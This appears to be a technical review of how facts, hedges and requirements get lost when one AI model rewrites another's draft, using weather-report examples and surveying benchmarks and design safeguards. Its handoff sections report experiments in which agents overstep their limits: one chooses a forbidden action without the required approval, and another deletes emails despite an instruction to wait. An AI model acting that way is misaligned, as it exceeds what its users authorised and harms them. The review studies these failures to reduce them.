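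Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to discussion of the paper. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and argues that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, since the tools in the experiment were basic, but the reply contains no measurements of such systems. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 edits, and of less than 1% on average for Python code.

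The paper dates from April 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. Scores had risen quickly until then, from 14.7% after twenty edits for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, a model 16 months newer. Later benchmarks suggest that editing documents is still difficult. *WordEval* (2026), published in November, tests eight agent systems on editing Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when a task combined several edits. *DocOps* (2026) reports a similar decline on tasks that require an agent to keep track of a document over many steps. Both benchmarks test whether agents can carry out difficult instructions, so neither gives an updated figure for how much content a model loses per rewrite.

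### Small losses and rare large failures

Even a very low rate of loss per fact can affect many reports. If a draft contains n facts and each survives the rewrite independently with probability p, the chance that all of them survive is pⁿ. With 20 facts and a 99% chance for each:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So 82% of the reports would keep every fact unchanged. A second rewrite with the same error rate would reduce that share to 67%. To keep every fact unchanged in 99% of reports after one rewrite, the Writer could lose or change only about one fact in 2,000.

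This calculation assumes that the Writer is no more likely to lose a fact from a report if it has already lost another. DELEGATE-52 contradicts that. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score drops by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and the share was even higher for most weaker models. In other round trips, the documents came back almost perfect. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.5%.

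For example, suppose the Writer loses 1% of the facts in 100 reports of 20 facts each, or 20 of 2,000. If the losses were independent, about 18 reports would have an error, nearly always a single one, and only about one report in 23,000 would lose four or more facts. Suppose instead that four reports lose four facts each and four others lose one each. Then only eight reports have an error, so 92% are intact instead of 82%, but one report in 25 has lost a fifth of its facts.

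A small test could easily miss failures like these. If they affect 4% of reports, a sample of 20 has a 44% chance of containing none.

Failures also seem more likely for some documents or tasks than for others. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk of 13.9%, about 78% of GPT 5.4's runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. The gap could also have other causes, since later round trips often repeated earlier tasks and a badly damaged document has fewer points left to lose. Still, testing a Writer on many different drafts would be safer than testing it many times on the same few.

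### Why low temperature can help and harm

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and a temperature of zero gives greedy decoding. The experiments seem to support conflicting advice about how to set it.

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama translate 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures. At temperatures near zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1, it fell fastest and kept falling. One article reported that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations because fans booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds near zero, the text still included the fines and the booing. At 0.75, it had become a story about anthems that people "deemed offensive", and at 1 it mentioned only sanctions for unspecified "incidents". Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding made certainty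 shifts more common.

These results are compatible if randomness and a model's habits cause different errors. A random error can happen in any round, and the next round treats it as part of the text, so these errors accumulate. A low temperature prevents most of them, but it can reinforce a habit such as leaving out hedges.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of repeated rewriting. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B rephrased "We begin with a prologue" by changing "begin" to "start", then alternated between the two words in later rounds. Llama 3.1 8B first changed the sentence to "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and a sentence about "the narrative". Llama's chain was stable, but the first round removed the "we" and no later round restored it.

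No experiment seems to have measured facts and certainty in the same texts at several temperatures, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. The two experiments also used different models and tasks. For a Writer, the number of rounds is probably the most important difference, because low temperature helps most when errors can accumulate over many rounds. A Writer that rewrites once gets little of that benefit but may still drop more hedges.

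### What structural edits leave out

DELEGATE-52 contains no purely stylistic edits. Laban and colleagues excluded requests such as "improve the writing style" because no instruction could reliably restore the original. A model that has made a formal bulletin chatty could make it formal again in many reasonable ways, so a difference from the original wouldn't prove that a fact had changed.

Its scores are therefore not error rates for a Writer, whose own rate could be higher or lower. Splitting and merging a ledger means moving every entry, which creates more chances for error than rewording sentences in place. GPT 5.2 did score lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying, though the correlations were tiny (below 0.1). But models also did worse on natural prose than on repetitive documents full of numbers. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering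 files and 89.9% on everyday documents such as calendars. A weather draft is prose with many numbers, so it is hard to say which group it resembles more.

The similarity programs may also miss errors that are typical of stylistic rewriting. They compare elements such as ingredients and quantities, which could easily stay the same when a rewrite makes a claim sound more or less certain. They could also undercount additions, because a model might add an unsupported remark in the first edit and remove it in the second, and the document would still get a perfect score.

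A round-trip score can also miss unfinished work, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. GPT 5.4, used as a judge, judged that models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the edits it examined. DELEGATE-52 scores only the document that comes back at the end of the round trip, not the text at the halfway point, which is what the reader of a two-stage report gets.

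## Studies of handoffs between agents

A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. At the handoff in a two-stage report, the Writer receives the whole draft and only has to reword it, but in most handoffs researchers have studied, the sender first decides what to pass on. For example, an agent that has collected a customer's requirements over a long conversation may send a programming agent one paragraph of instructions.

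The receiver usually can't tell what is missing. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on handling agents' long histories, explains that two different histories can have the same summary, so an agent that has only the summary cannot know which history it came from. For instance, a bulletin that doesn't mention gusts could come from a draft that found them harmless or from one that had no gust data. The sender also has to choose what to keep before anybody knows which details will matter.

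Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, because the receiver acts on what it gets. A missing detail can therefore lead an agent to do something it should not.

### From "must" to "maybe"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but sharing it requires a security approval that nobody has given. The source record specifies who can approve, which actions are forbidden until they do, and what the agent may do instead, such as requesting approval.

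Each test used separate model calls for three roles. A reviewer read everything and identified the missing approval, a generator wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff and the task but not the full policy. The reviewer identified the problem in all 1,296 episodes of the main test, so later failures came from the handoff or the executor.

Sun and colleagues varied how the generator wrote the handoff. They counted a requirement as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out something the executor needed to act on it. The table shows some of these conditions.

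| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |

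The multi-step summaries lost or weakened the description of the missing approval in 73.6% of cases, so many of the failures counted in the 97.2% were probably plain omissions rather than cases of a "must" becoming a "maybe". The other conditions fit the title better. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the approval still appears in the handoff, but as a formality that should not block the deadline, and the executor asks to send the summary.

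These rates are also not estimates of how often requirements weaken in ordinary use, because many of the conditions included pressure to continue, such as a deadline or an apparent consensus. A milder test used 48 episodes for each kind of summary. A light, one-step summary deactivated the requirement in 25% of them and never led to a forbidden action. A normal two-step handoff deactivated it every time and led to a forbidden action in 54.2%. (The generator simulated the steps within a single response, so these were not separate agents.)

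The results also differed greatly between models. Across all conditions, including those that passed the requirement on in full, DeepSeek V4 Pro deactivated it in 70.4% of episodes without extended reasoning and 64.8% with extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9% and 17.6% respectively, though in a separate, smaller test.

### Present in the text but no longer governing it

Sun and colleagues distinguish "semantic availability", meaning that the information is still in the text, from "operational preservation", meaning that it still determines what the next agent may do. They tested the difference by repairing damaged handoffs. Without repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Adding a description of the missing approval reduced the rate only to 73.4%, but adding a label that marked the action as blocked reduced it to zero.

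The experiment's design partly explains that result. The executor was told to obey an explicit block but not to let caveats stop it, so a label was bound to work better than a description. When Sun and colleagues instead told the executor to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were as damaged as before. An agent can therefore behave correctly after a bad handoff, and checking only its final action would miss the damage.

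A weather warning could lose its force in the same way. Suppose that the warnings field of a draft for Da Nang contained this invented text:

> Localized flooding is possible on 23 October. Keep low-lying roads closed until crews have inspected them.

A Writer might turn it into a clause in the introduction:

> Thursday will be wet, with localized flooding possible on low-lying roads, which crews will inspect, before calmer weather at the weekend.

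The flooding, the roads, the inspection and the word "possible" are all still in the sentence, but the requirement that the roads stay closed is gone. A check for those topics would miss this change, and so would a judge comparing how certain the flood risk sounds. Fact recall would fall only if someone had listed the closure as a separate claim.

The sister weather system seems more exposed to this than the AI-Meteorologist, because its Writer merges the warnings into an introduction instead of keeping them in a separate field. In the table above, summaries deactivated far fewer requirements when they kept fixed fields. But weather drafts mostly describe hazards and rarely give orders, so they contain fewer requirements to weaken. A road manager who reads "flooding possible" can also still decide to close the road, whereas Sun and colleagues' executor had instructions not to make that kind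 of decision.

### Instructions lost when an agent summarises its history

Agents lose instructions in a similar way when a conversation becomes too long for the model and the software replaces it with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, when a scripted message asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

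When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This fits Sun and colleagues' distinction, since the instruction was present but the agent did not always follow it. One summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted similar instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 instructions. The artificial insertions may explain part of the gap, but even when Wang and colleagues used requirements that were already part of real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. The share of instructions that an average summary keeps is therefore very uncertain.

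In the coding sessions, summaries dropped rules about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A summary that describes what to build but omits a prohibition still looks complete.

### Details that the sender had but did not pass on

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a paraphrase that loses an essential detail. In this benchmark, a model builds an agent for a business. A coordinating agent interviews a simulated customer, then delegates the programming to a second agent, which sees only the coordinator's written instructions.

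For some tasks, the finished program has to read attached documents from a field called "file_data". Srivastava and colleagues searched 292 builds for cases in which the coordinator had this name but did not pass it to the programming agent, and found 29 (9.9%). Only 126 of the builds involved attachments, so the error occurred in 23% of the builds where it was possible. In one build, the coordinator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The programming agent guessed several other field names, and the program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

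Of the 29 cases, 24 came from the compliance-review task, in which the program looks for policy violations in documents. Builds of that task that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. But the lost name may explain only part of this gap, because weaker models lost it more often and probably also wrote worse programs. GPT-OSS 120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds with attachments, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The gap was smaller between two builds by Claude Opus 4.8. The one in the example scored 0.37, and another whose instructions mentioned the file data scored 0.50.

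Software can also discard information before any model can select it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that searches system records for the causes of computer faults. The agent's software cut off long results at a fixed length, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt used less than 6% of the available space. In these shortened results, a field near the end reached the model in only 4.7% of calls, while another field reached it in 99.3%.

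Sehgal and colleagues then tested whether this loss caused wrong answers. It didn't for faults that showed up in several places. The agent found the cause in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them. With the cuts, it needed 28% more tool calls because it had to recover the information another way. In a test on a real, larger system, where the evidence was in one place, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them. That sample is too small to settle the question, but a Writer that receives only the draft is closer to this second test, since it has no tools for recovering a missing measurement.

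The same agent divided its work among several workers. Of 554 workers, 98 passed nothing on, and the next step treated the missing results as "nothing found". In the AI-Meteorologist, warnings are optional, so an empty field could mean that there is no hazard or that the Meteorologist failed to report one. The Writer would probably assume there is no hazard in both cases.

### Conclusions that an agent has not reached yet

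In all of these cases, the sender started with the information. Yibo Liu (2026; not the Liu who built the weather captioning system), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied agents that first had to work it out. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5. Either one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each and left the next player a note of up to 300 characters.

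The notes were long enough, because all six models scored at least 4.61 when they received a note of the same length from the game's designer. Yet each model's gain was 19% to 48% smaller when it learned through the chain of notes than when it remembered its own games.

To find out why, Liu varied what the agents received. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

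| What the player had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record of other agents' games | 4.29 |
| Memory of its own games | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not in itself lower the score, since a new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played the games. Summarizing the full record in one short note lowered the score by 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.82. Across all 56 games, letting the note's writer see the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Asking for a ledger of confirmed and unconfirmed rules did not help.

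Most of this loss would not occur in a two-stage report, because the Writer doesn't have to discover anything. Once a note stated a rule correctly, the next note from GPT-6.1 Sol also had it right 89% of the time. The chain mainly had trouble adding rules that no note contained yet. But the loss from summarising summaries could affect a service that shortens a draft into a bulletin and then the bulletin into a phone alert. It might lose less by writing the alert from the draft.

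### How many failures come from communication

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures of seven multi-agent systems and put about 32% of them under "inter-agent misalignment". This category covers much more than information lost between agents. Its largest part, 13.2% of all failures, consists of agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, which could happen to an agent working alone. Agents withholding information account for only 0.85%.

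That last figure may be too low. An annotator can easily see that two agents contradict each other, but can notice an omission only by knowing what information the sender had. Srivastava and colleagues found the missing field names only because they searched for one specific detail on both sides of the handoff. The systems Cemri and colleagues studied also used older models, so the shares may have changed since then.

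### Whether the two kinds of drift conflict

The handoffs in Sun and colleagues' experiment weakened firm requirements, while Belem and colleagues found that most models strengthen hedged claims more often than they weaken them. A drift towards the middle, in which weak statements get stronger and strong ones get weaker, could explain both results. Belem and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since most of the models also weakened some of the most certain findings.

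However, Belem and colleagues measured how certain claims were, while Sun and colleagues measured whether requirements were still binding. A text can still say with complete certainty that an approval is missing after the missing approval has stopped preventing anything. Belem and colleagues' judge might find no change in that case. Sun and colleagues' measure of deactivation isn't designed to detect a "may" that becomes "will" in a factual claim.

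Both changes can happen in one sentence. The handoff that weakened the approval requirement by calling it a formality also stated as certain that the approval "will be completed" later, which nobody had promised. Hedges and requirements both give a reader reasons to pause, and a model whose prompt emphasises getting the job done may tend to remove both.

This is a guess, and the radiology experiments suggest that it doesn't hold everywhere. The patient summaries that Paschali and colleagues tested often added follow-up advice, which made them more demanding than the originals. Medical advice for patients is usually cautious, whereas Sun and colleagues' prompts often favoured going ahead. The direction of the drift probably depends on the kind of text requested. No experiment seems to have tracked both hedged claims and firm requirements through the same rewrites.

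Handoffs can also make claims sound more certain. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent may choose between two options by a narrow margin, but the next agent sees only the choice. They call this "confidence laundering" because a doubtful decision then looks settled. The weather system's "frontal_passage" keyword, which leaves out the second possible cause, is a small example. In Shi and colleagues' tests, passing on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model.

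### What applies to a Writer with the whole draft

Much of the loss in these experiments came from selecting or summarising, and a Writer that receives the whole draft avoids that loss. Length alone also makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues shortened the histories from 100,000 tokens to 10,000, the share of instructions that survived rose to about 90% in the most favourable setting, and a weather draft is far shorter than that. Liu found that a new agent can use a full record as well as the original agent can, which is also encouraging, although those agents were playing a game rather than rewriting the record.

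This changes when a reader asks for a short report, because the Writer then has to choose what to keep, and the reader can't see what it left out. A determined reader could recover a missing rainfall total from the weather tables attached to the AI-Meteorologist's report, but not a missing judgement. Someone who asked for three sentences probably won't study the tables anyway.

Rewording can cause some of the other losses even when the Writer doesn't mean to leave anything out. It can turn a requirement into a remark, as in the flooding example, or replace an exact term that somebody needs, as the coordinator did with "file_data". If a draft contained an official orange warning and the Writer called it "a serious warning", the sentence would read well and sound about as urgent, but a school whose emergency plan starts at orange would no longer know whether to close.

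## Designs that limit what the second stage can change

The Writer can't turn an orange warning into "a serious warning" if the software never lets it rewrite warnings. Developers can build limits like this in several ways, most of which reduce the Writer's stylistic freedom. The effect of these limits also depends on the Writer's input, because the Writer can't check or restore information it doesn't receive.

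### What the Writer can do with only the draft

Call the source data S, the draft D and the rewrite R. If R depends on S only through D, as in the AI-Meteorologist, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

Here I(X; Y) is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, the rewrite cannot contain more information about the data than the draft does.

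The proof is short. The information that the draft and the rewrite together give about the data can be added up in two orders:

I(S; D) + I(S; R | D) = I(S; R) + I(S; D | R)

The second term on the left is zero, because the rewrite adds nothing about the data for anyone who already has the draft. Therefore:

I(S; D) − I(S; R) = I(S; D | R) ≥ 0

The difference is the information the rewrite lost. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a result of the same form for messages between agents.

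Suppose the strongest gust could have had any of eight equally likely speeds, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the draft describes the gust only as "light" or "strong", with four speeds in each group, it contains 1 bit of information about the speed, and no rewrite of that draft can narrow the speed down further.

The inequality limits information, but a rewrite can still contain fewer false statements than its draft. If the Meteorologist had written 92 m/s instead of 9.2 m/s, the Writer might have guessed that a decimal point was missing, because 92 m/s would rank with the strongest hurricanes on record. The Writer would have had no reason to doubt an error such as 8.2 m/s, and no way to check it.

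### Giving the Writer the tables

A Writer that also receives the tables can look up a doubtful number, and the inequality no longer limits it to what the draft contains. But it can also misread the tables. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) notes that models sometimes state wrong values even when their input is correct. In one case it cites, a model given an altered drug dosage sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. In the sleep reports that Cheng and colleagues studied, wrong numbers became far more common when a model had to compare the measurements itself.

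Tables also make the Writer harder to test, because if it replaces a figure in the draft, somebody has to check whether the change was a correction or a mistake. Correcting the draft before the Writer gets it can avoid this. Sukhorukov and colleagues plan to do so with a loop in which a critic compares the summary, proof and keywords with the tables and a corrector makes minimal changes, but they haven't tested it yet.

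### Copying protected fields

In the simplest design, the software sends the Writer only the fields it may rewrite and copies the others into the final report. If the Writer needs a protected field for context, the software can send that field too and ignore any new version of it.

The AI-Meteorologist could easily copy parts of its analysis into the report unchanged, because the analysis already has separate fields. The Da Nang warning would then keep the phrase "potential for localized flooding". But the Writer could still put "flooding is expected" in the preamble above it, which would contradict the warning. Copying also preserves mistakes, such as the "warm_anomaly" keyword for Manila.

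*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a system for statistical reports in which code prints all the numerical content and the model writes only short connecting paragraphs. Code also fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before the model starts. If the model's output lacks a required section, the system produces no report.

Copying numbers doesn't protect a claim's direction or strength, such as "below normal" and "likely" in a weather report, so it is valuable to fix those as well. The model could still change them in its connecting paragraphs, but it has far fewer chances to do so than a Writer that rewrites everything.

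### Replacing values with placeholders

Placeholders, which are labels that stand for values, prevent the Writer from miscopying numbers. The software replaces the values in the draft with labels, the Writer builds new sentences around the labels, and the software puts the values back.

The Da Nang draft mentions "increased wind speeds up to 9.2 m/s" on 23 October. With a placeholder, the steps could be:

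1. The software sends the Writer "increased wind speeds up to {WIND}".
2. The Writer returns "Expect gusts of {WIND} on Thursday."
3. The software confirms that {WIND} is still there and fills it in: "Expect gusts of 9.2 m/s on Thursday."

The number is unchanged, but the sentence is wrong because 9.2 m/s was the wind speed, not the gust. The words "up to" are also missing. Kasner and Dušek's early system had the same weakness.

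Having each placeholder cover a longer phrase would make this kind of error easier to notice. If {WIND} stood for "wind speeds of up to 9.2 m/s", the Writer's sentence would become "Expect gusts of wind speeds of up to 9.2 m/s", which is clumsy enough for an editor to notice. A placeholder could also protect a hedge by standing for "a likely front or tropical disturbance". But the more words each placeholder covers, the more the rewrite sounds like the draft.

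A descriptive label may also prevent the mistake. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about structured data using field names in place of values. In 20 basketball reports per model, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field for their context. A program that searched finished texts for matching values linked only 35% to 46% of the values correctly, presumably because many players have the same statistics. A label such as "wind_speed_max" would probably cause fewer errors than {WIND}, but the models writing the basketball reports could also see the values, which may have helped them.

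Placeholders had mixed effects on the writing. Without examples to follow, GPT-4 scored higher on BLEU with placeholders than without them for short biographies (33.3 against 30.1), but lower for basketball reports (2.2 against 4.9). When it wrote an ordinary basketball report first and then inserted the placeholders, it scored 4.7. In a test on obituaries, where the model had examples, texts with placeholders left 6.8% of questions unanswered, against 5.5% for texts without them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that the method favours precision over recall.

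The software must also have the right value to insert. In *FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025), a model sees the user's question and a table's column names but none of the table's data. It writes a database query to fetch the values and a template to present them. People checked 200 examples and found that the template presented the fetched values correctly in 98%, but the query fetched the right values in only 94%. Yuan and colleagues multiply these rates to estimate that about 92% of the summaries are correct. The wrong queries had passed a vote by three models before the system used them.

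In a two-stage report, the values come from the draft, so the Meteorologist's mistakes correspond to the bad queries. Placeholders would copy a wrong rainfall total into the final report as reliably as a correct one.

### Letting the model propose small edits

The Writer can return a list of changes, such as "replace 'precipitation' with 'rain' in sentence 4", instead of a whole new text. Code makes these changes and leaves everything else alone, so a Writer that edits three of a draft's 12 statements cannot alter the other nine.

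The software has to enforce the limit, because the models in DELEGATE-52 often used file-editing tools to write whole files out again.

In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) tested small edits to configuration files for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. The files are written in YAML, a text format. Each of the 83 tasks was to change one value, such as a memory limit, and nothing else.

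In Davineni's design, a model names the object, the field and the new value. Code then finds the exact characters of the old value and replaces only those. If the code can't find the field, or can't choose between several possible matches, it makes no change. Davineni compared this design with a model that rewrote the whole file and a model that wrote a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. Davineni ran every task five times with each of two models.

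| Method | Correct with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code replaces the value | 100% | 100% |
| Model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Model writes a diff, applied strictly | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| The same, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |

The strict program rejected most diffs because their line numbers were wrong, so Davineni tried Sonnet's 415 diffs with GNU patch, a standard tool that tolerates such mistakes. It accepted 96.4% of them, but misapplied 14.0% of all 415 without reporting an error, or 20.2% when it also ignored differences in spacing. A typical cause was that the same lines also appeared under a different object.

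An edit to "light rain" in a weather report could likewise change the wrong day if the phrase appears under both Monday and Wednesday. A stricter program avoided this error by accepting a diff only when its lines matched exactly one place. It applied 67.5% of the diffs, all correctly.

The 100% in the table was achieved by code that received the correct change ready-made, with no model taking part in the edit, while the baseline models had to work from a description in words. The experiment shows that code can reliably apply a known change, but not that a model would choose good changes. About 80 of the tasks also came from a single file, and the method handles only single values.

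Sonnet's score for rewriting the whole file is encouraging for ordinary Writers, because the model reproduced a file of about 9,300 tokens correctly in nearly every run. But its ten failures fell on six tasks that it completed correctly in other runs, so one successful trial of a Writer would not show that the next run will be correct. A model also has many more reasons to alter a sentence when it is asked to change the tone than when it is asked to change one number.

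*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) applies small edits to AI-drafted scientific manuscripts. The model may replace at most 40 consecutive lines. The software accepts the edit only if the manuscript still compiles into a PDF, every citation is in the bibliography or the previous version, and every experimental number is in the log of results. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles, making 192 repair jobs. Each article also contained an unrelated sentence about an encoder with 12 layers. Scripts made the repairs for both PatchWrite and a baseline that rewrote a larger block, and Yang scripted the baseline to change 12 layers to 16 every time. PatchWrite preserved the unrelated sentence in all 192 jobs, and the baseline preserved it in none. The comparison shows that a successful repair can hide an unrelated change, but it doesn't measure how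 often a real model makes one.

Yang then had real models propose the edits. The software accepted 75% of those from Qwen3.7-plus. The rejected edits all deleted a line by replacing it with nothing, which the rules didn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into invisible comments instead, the software accepted every edit. But the share of accepted edits that fully repaired the fault fell from 94% to 85%, mostly because a strict check counted a commented-out fault as still present. With Kimi K2.6, the software accepted 87.5% of the edits, and 91% of these repaired the fault.

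Yang notes that a detail can appear in the source text and still be wrong where it is used. One accepted edit replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence in the same article. The "gusts of 9.2 m/s" error would also pass, because 9.2 is in the draft.

When PatchWrite rejects an edit, it rewrites the whole section instead, which again risks changing the facts. A weather-report system would do better to keep the draft's sentence. The articles were also very short, and PatchWrite is part of a commercial product from a company Yang is affiliated with. That product's logs are some evidence that such checks are needed. In 45 of 157 draft snapshots, a table contained at least one number missing from the log, although an incomplete log could also explain this.

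### Writing the report in one stage

A developer can also drop the Writer and have the Meteorologist write for the reader directly. No second model can then change the facts, but the Meteorologist can still misread the tables, and there is no separate draft to compare the report with.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the data-processing inequality to argue for single agents. They argue that an agent that receives only messages about a problem cannot have more information about the answer than one that has the whole problem. They tested this on questions that require several steps of reasoning, giving single agents and groups of agents the same total number of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, it averaged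 39.0%, against 37.6% for agents working in sequence.

The argument assumes that a model uses everything in a long input as well as it would in a short one, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* quotes as "perfect context utilization". *PACE* (2026) adds that the total budget must stay the same. Neither condition is certain to hold for weather reports, because large forecast tables may distract the model and a second stage normally gets extra tokens.

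If format demands harm analysis, a single model might analyse the weather less well because it also has to write in a particular style. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an early study of the effect of format demands, used simple formats with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. According to Fan, it found that stricter formats caused larger losses in reasoning. Fan also cites later work that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

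Fan's experiment suggests that instructions about prose do less harm than a rigid template. On the hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8 percentage points when it got detailed instructions for a prose answer and 36 when it had to put the same content into JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing with either. A request for a friendly tone seems closer to the prose instructions than to JSON, so a strong model might handle it with little loss.

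Lee and colleagues also tested writing tasks, which are closer to reports than maths problems are. A judge's quality score for Qwen3 32B fell by 6.8 points from 56.7 when the model had to write in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards. For GPT-5 nano, the losses were 4.8 and 1.5 points. Letting the models reason before they answered recovered much of the loss on reasoning problems but did not close the gap in writing. These results favour two stages, but the test changed markup rather than tone, and the judge scored quality rather than factual accuracy.

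**Removing one agent at a time.** The most relevant evidence on facts comes from Manoj, Vijayakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*. Their system at the e-commerce company Rakuten answers questions about business data. One agent queries the database, another analyses the results, and a third writes the report. A model judge checked 205 answers against the query results:

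| System | Answers without unsupported claims | Language quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.0% | 4.94 |
| Without the report writer | 90.4% | 3.42 |
| Without the analyst | 85.0% | 4.80 |
| One prompt for everything | 72.8% | 4.08 |

Removing the report writer lowered the first figure slightly, by about five answers, which could be chance. If the report writer had been adding many errors, the figure should have risen. Removing the analyst is the closest test of single-stage writing, because the report writer then had to work from the query results. About 16 more answers contained unsupported claims in that test, but Manoj and colleagues don't describe giving the writer new instructions for its larger job. The single prompt did much worse, but it also had to write the database queries.

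Each agent at Rakuten received the output of all the earlier agents, so these results don't show that a Writer is safe when it sees only the draft. The judge also checked the reports against the data, so it could have missed facts that the report writer dropped from the analysis. *EvidFuse* (2026) likewise found that reports with charts scored lower for readability and depth without a separate analysis agent, but those scores don't measure accuracy.

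Dropping the Writer is therefore not clearly safer. As a compromise, one model could write the analysis and then the finished report in a single response, while it still has the tables. Fan's models recovered most of their lost accuracy this way. The software could save the analysis as a draft so that somebody could still compare it with the report.

### The cost in stylistic freedom

How much a limit hinders the rewrite depends on what the reader asks for. The table compares the designs on four requests for the Da Nang report.

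| Request | Protected fields | Placeholders | Small edits | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendlier tone | Only outside the protected fields | Yes, around fixed values | Yes, within each sentence | Yes |
| Three sentences | No, if the protected fields are long | Yes, if the Writer may leave values out | Mostly by deleting sentences | Yes |
| Wind before rain | Only if code can reorder the fields | Yes | Difficult without moving whole sentences | Yes |
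| A Vietnamese version | Protected fields stay in English | Yes for numbers, but fixed phrases need translating | No, since every sentence changes | Yes |

Placeholders are especially hard to use in short reports. If the software requires every placeholder to appear, the Writer cannot reduce a draft full of measurements to three sentences, but if the Writer may leave some out, the software no longer prevents omissions. A developer could make a few values compulsory, such as the rainfall total and the flood warning, but would have to choose them separately for a city planner and a wind farm operator.

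Developers can also combine the designs. For Da Nang, the software could copy the warning exactly, use placeholders for the measurements and the "likely" cause, and let the Writer rewrite the rest. The Writer could still put "dry" where the draft has decreasing rain, since that sentence contains no number to protect, and only a check of the finished text could catch the error.

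## Checks that compare the rewrite with the draft

A developer can check the finished text with a few lines of code that match numbers, a second language model that reads both versions, or something in between. The constructed Da Nang bulletin is a good test case because the draft supports only one of its five claims, the 130 mm of rain. The four unsupported claims are that a front is the cause, that gusts reach 9.2 m/s, that flooding is expected and that the weather is dry by 25 October. Applying each check by hand shows what it would find if it made no mistakes, though real checkers make many.

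### Matching numbers, units and dates

A number matcher extracts every number, unit and date from both texts, converts them to a standard form and checks whether each item in the rewrite also appears in the draft. In the Da Nang bulletin it finds 130 mm, 9.2 m/s, 23 October and 25 October. The draft contains all four, so the bulletin passes even though four of its five claims are unsupported. The gust figure has the right number attached to the wrong quantity, and the other three errors don't involve a changed number.

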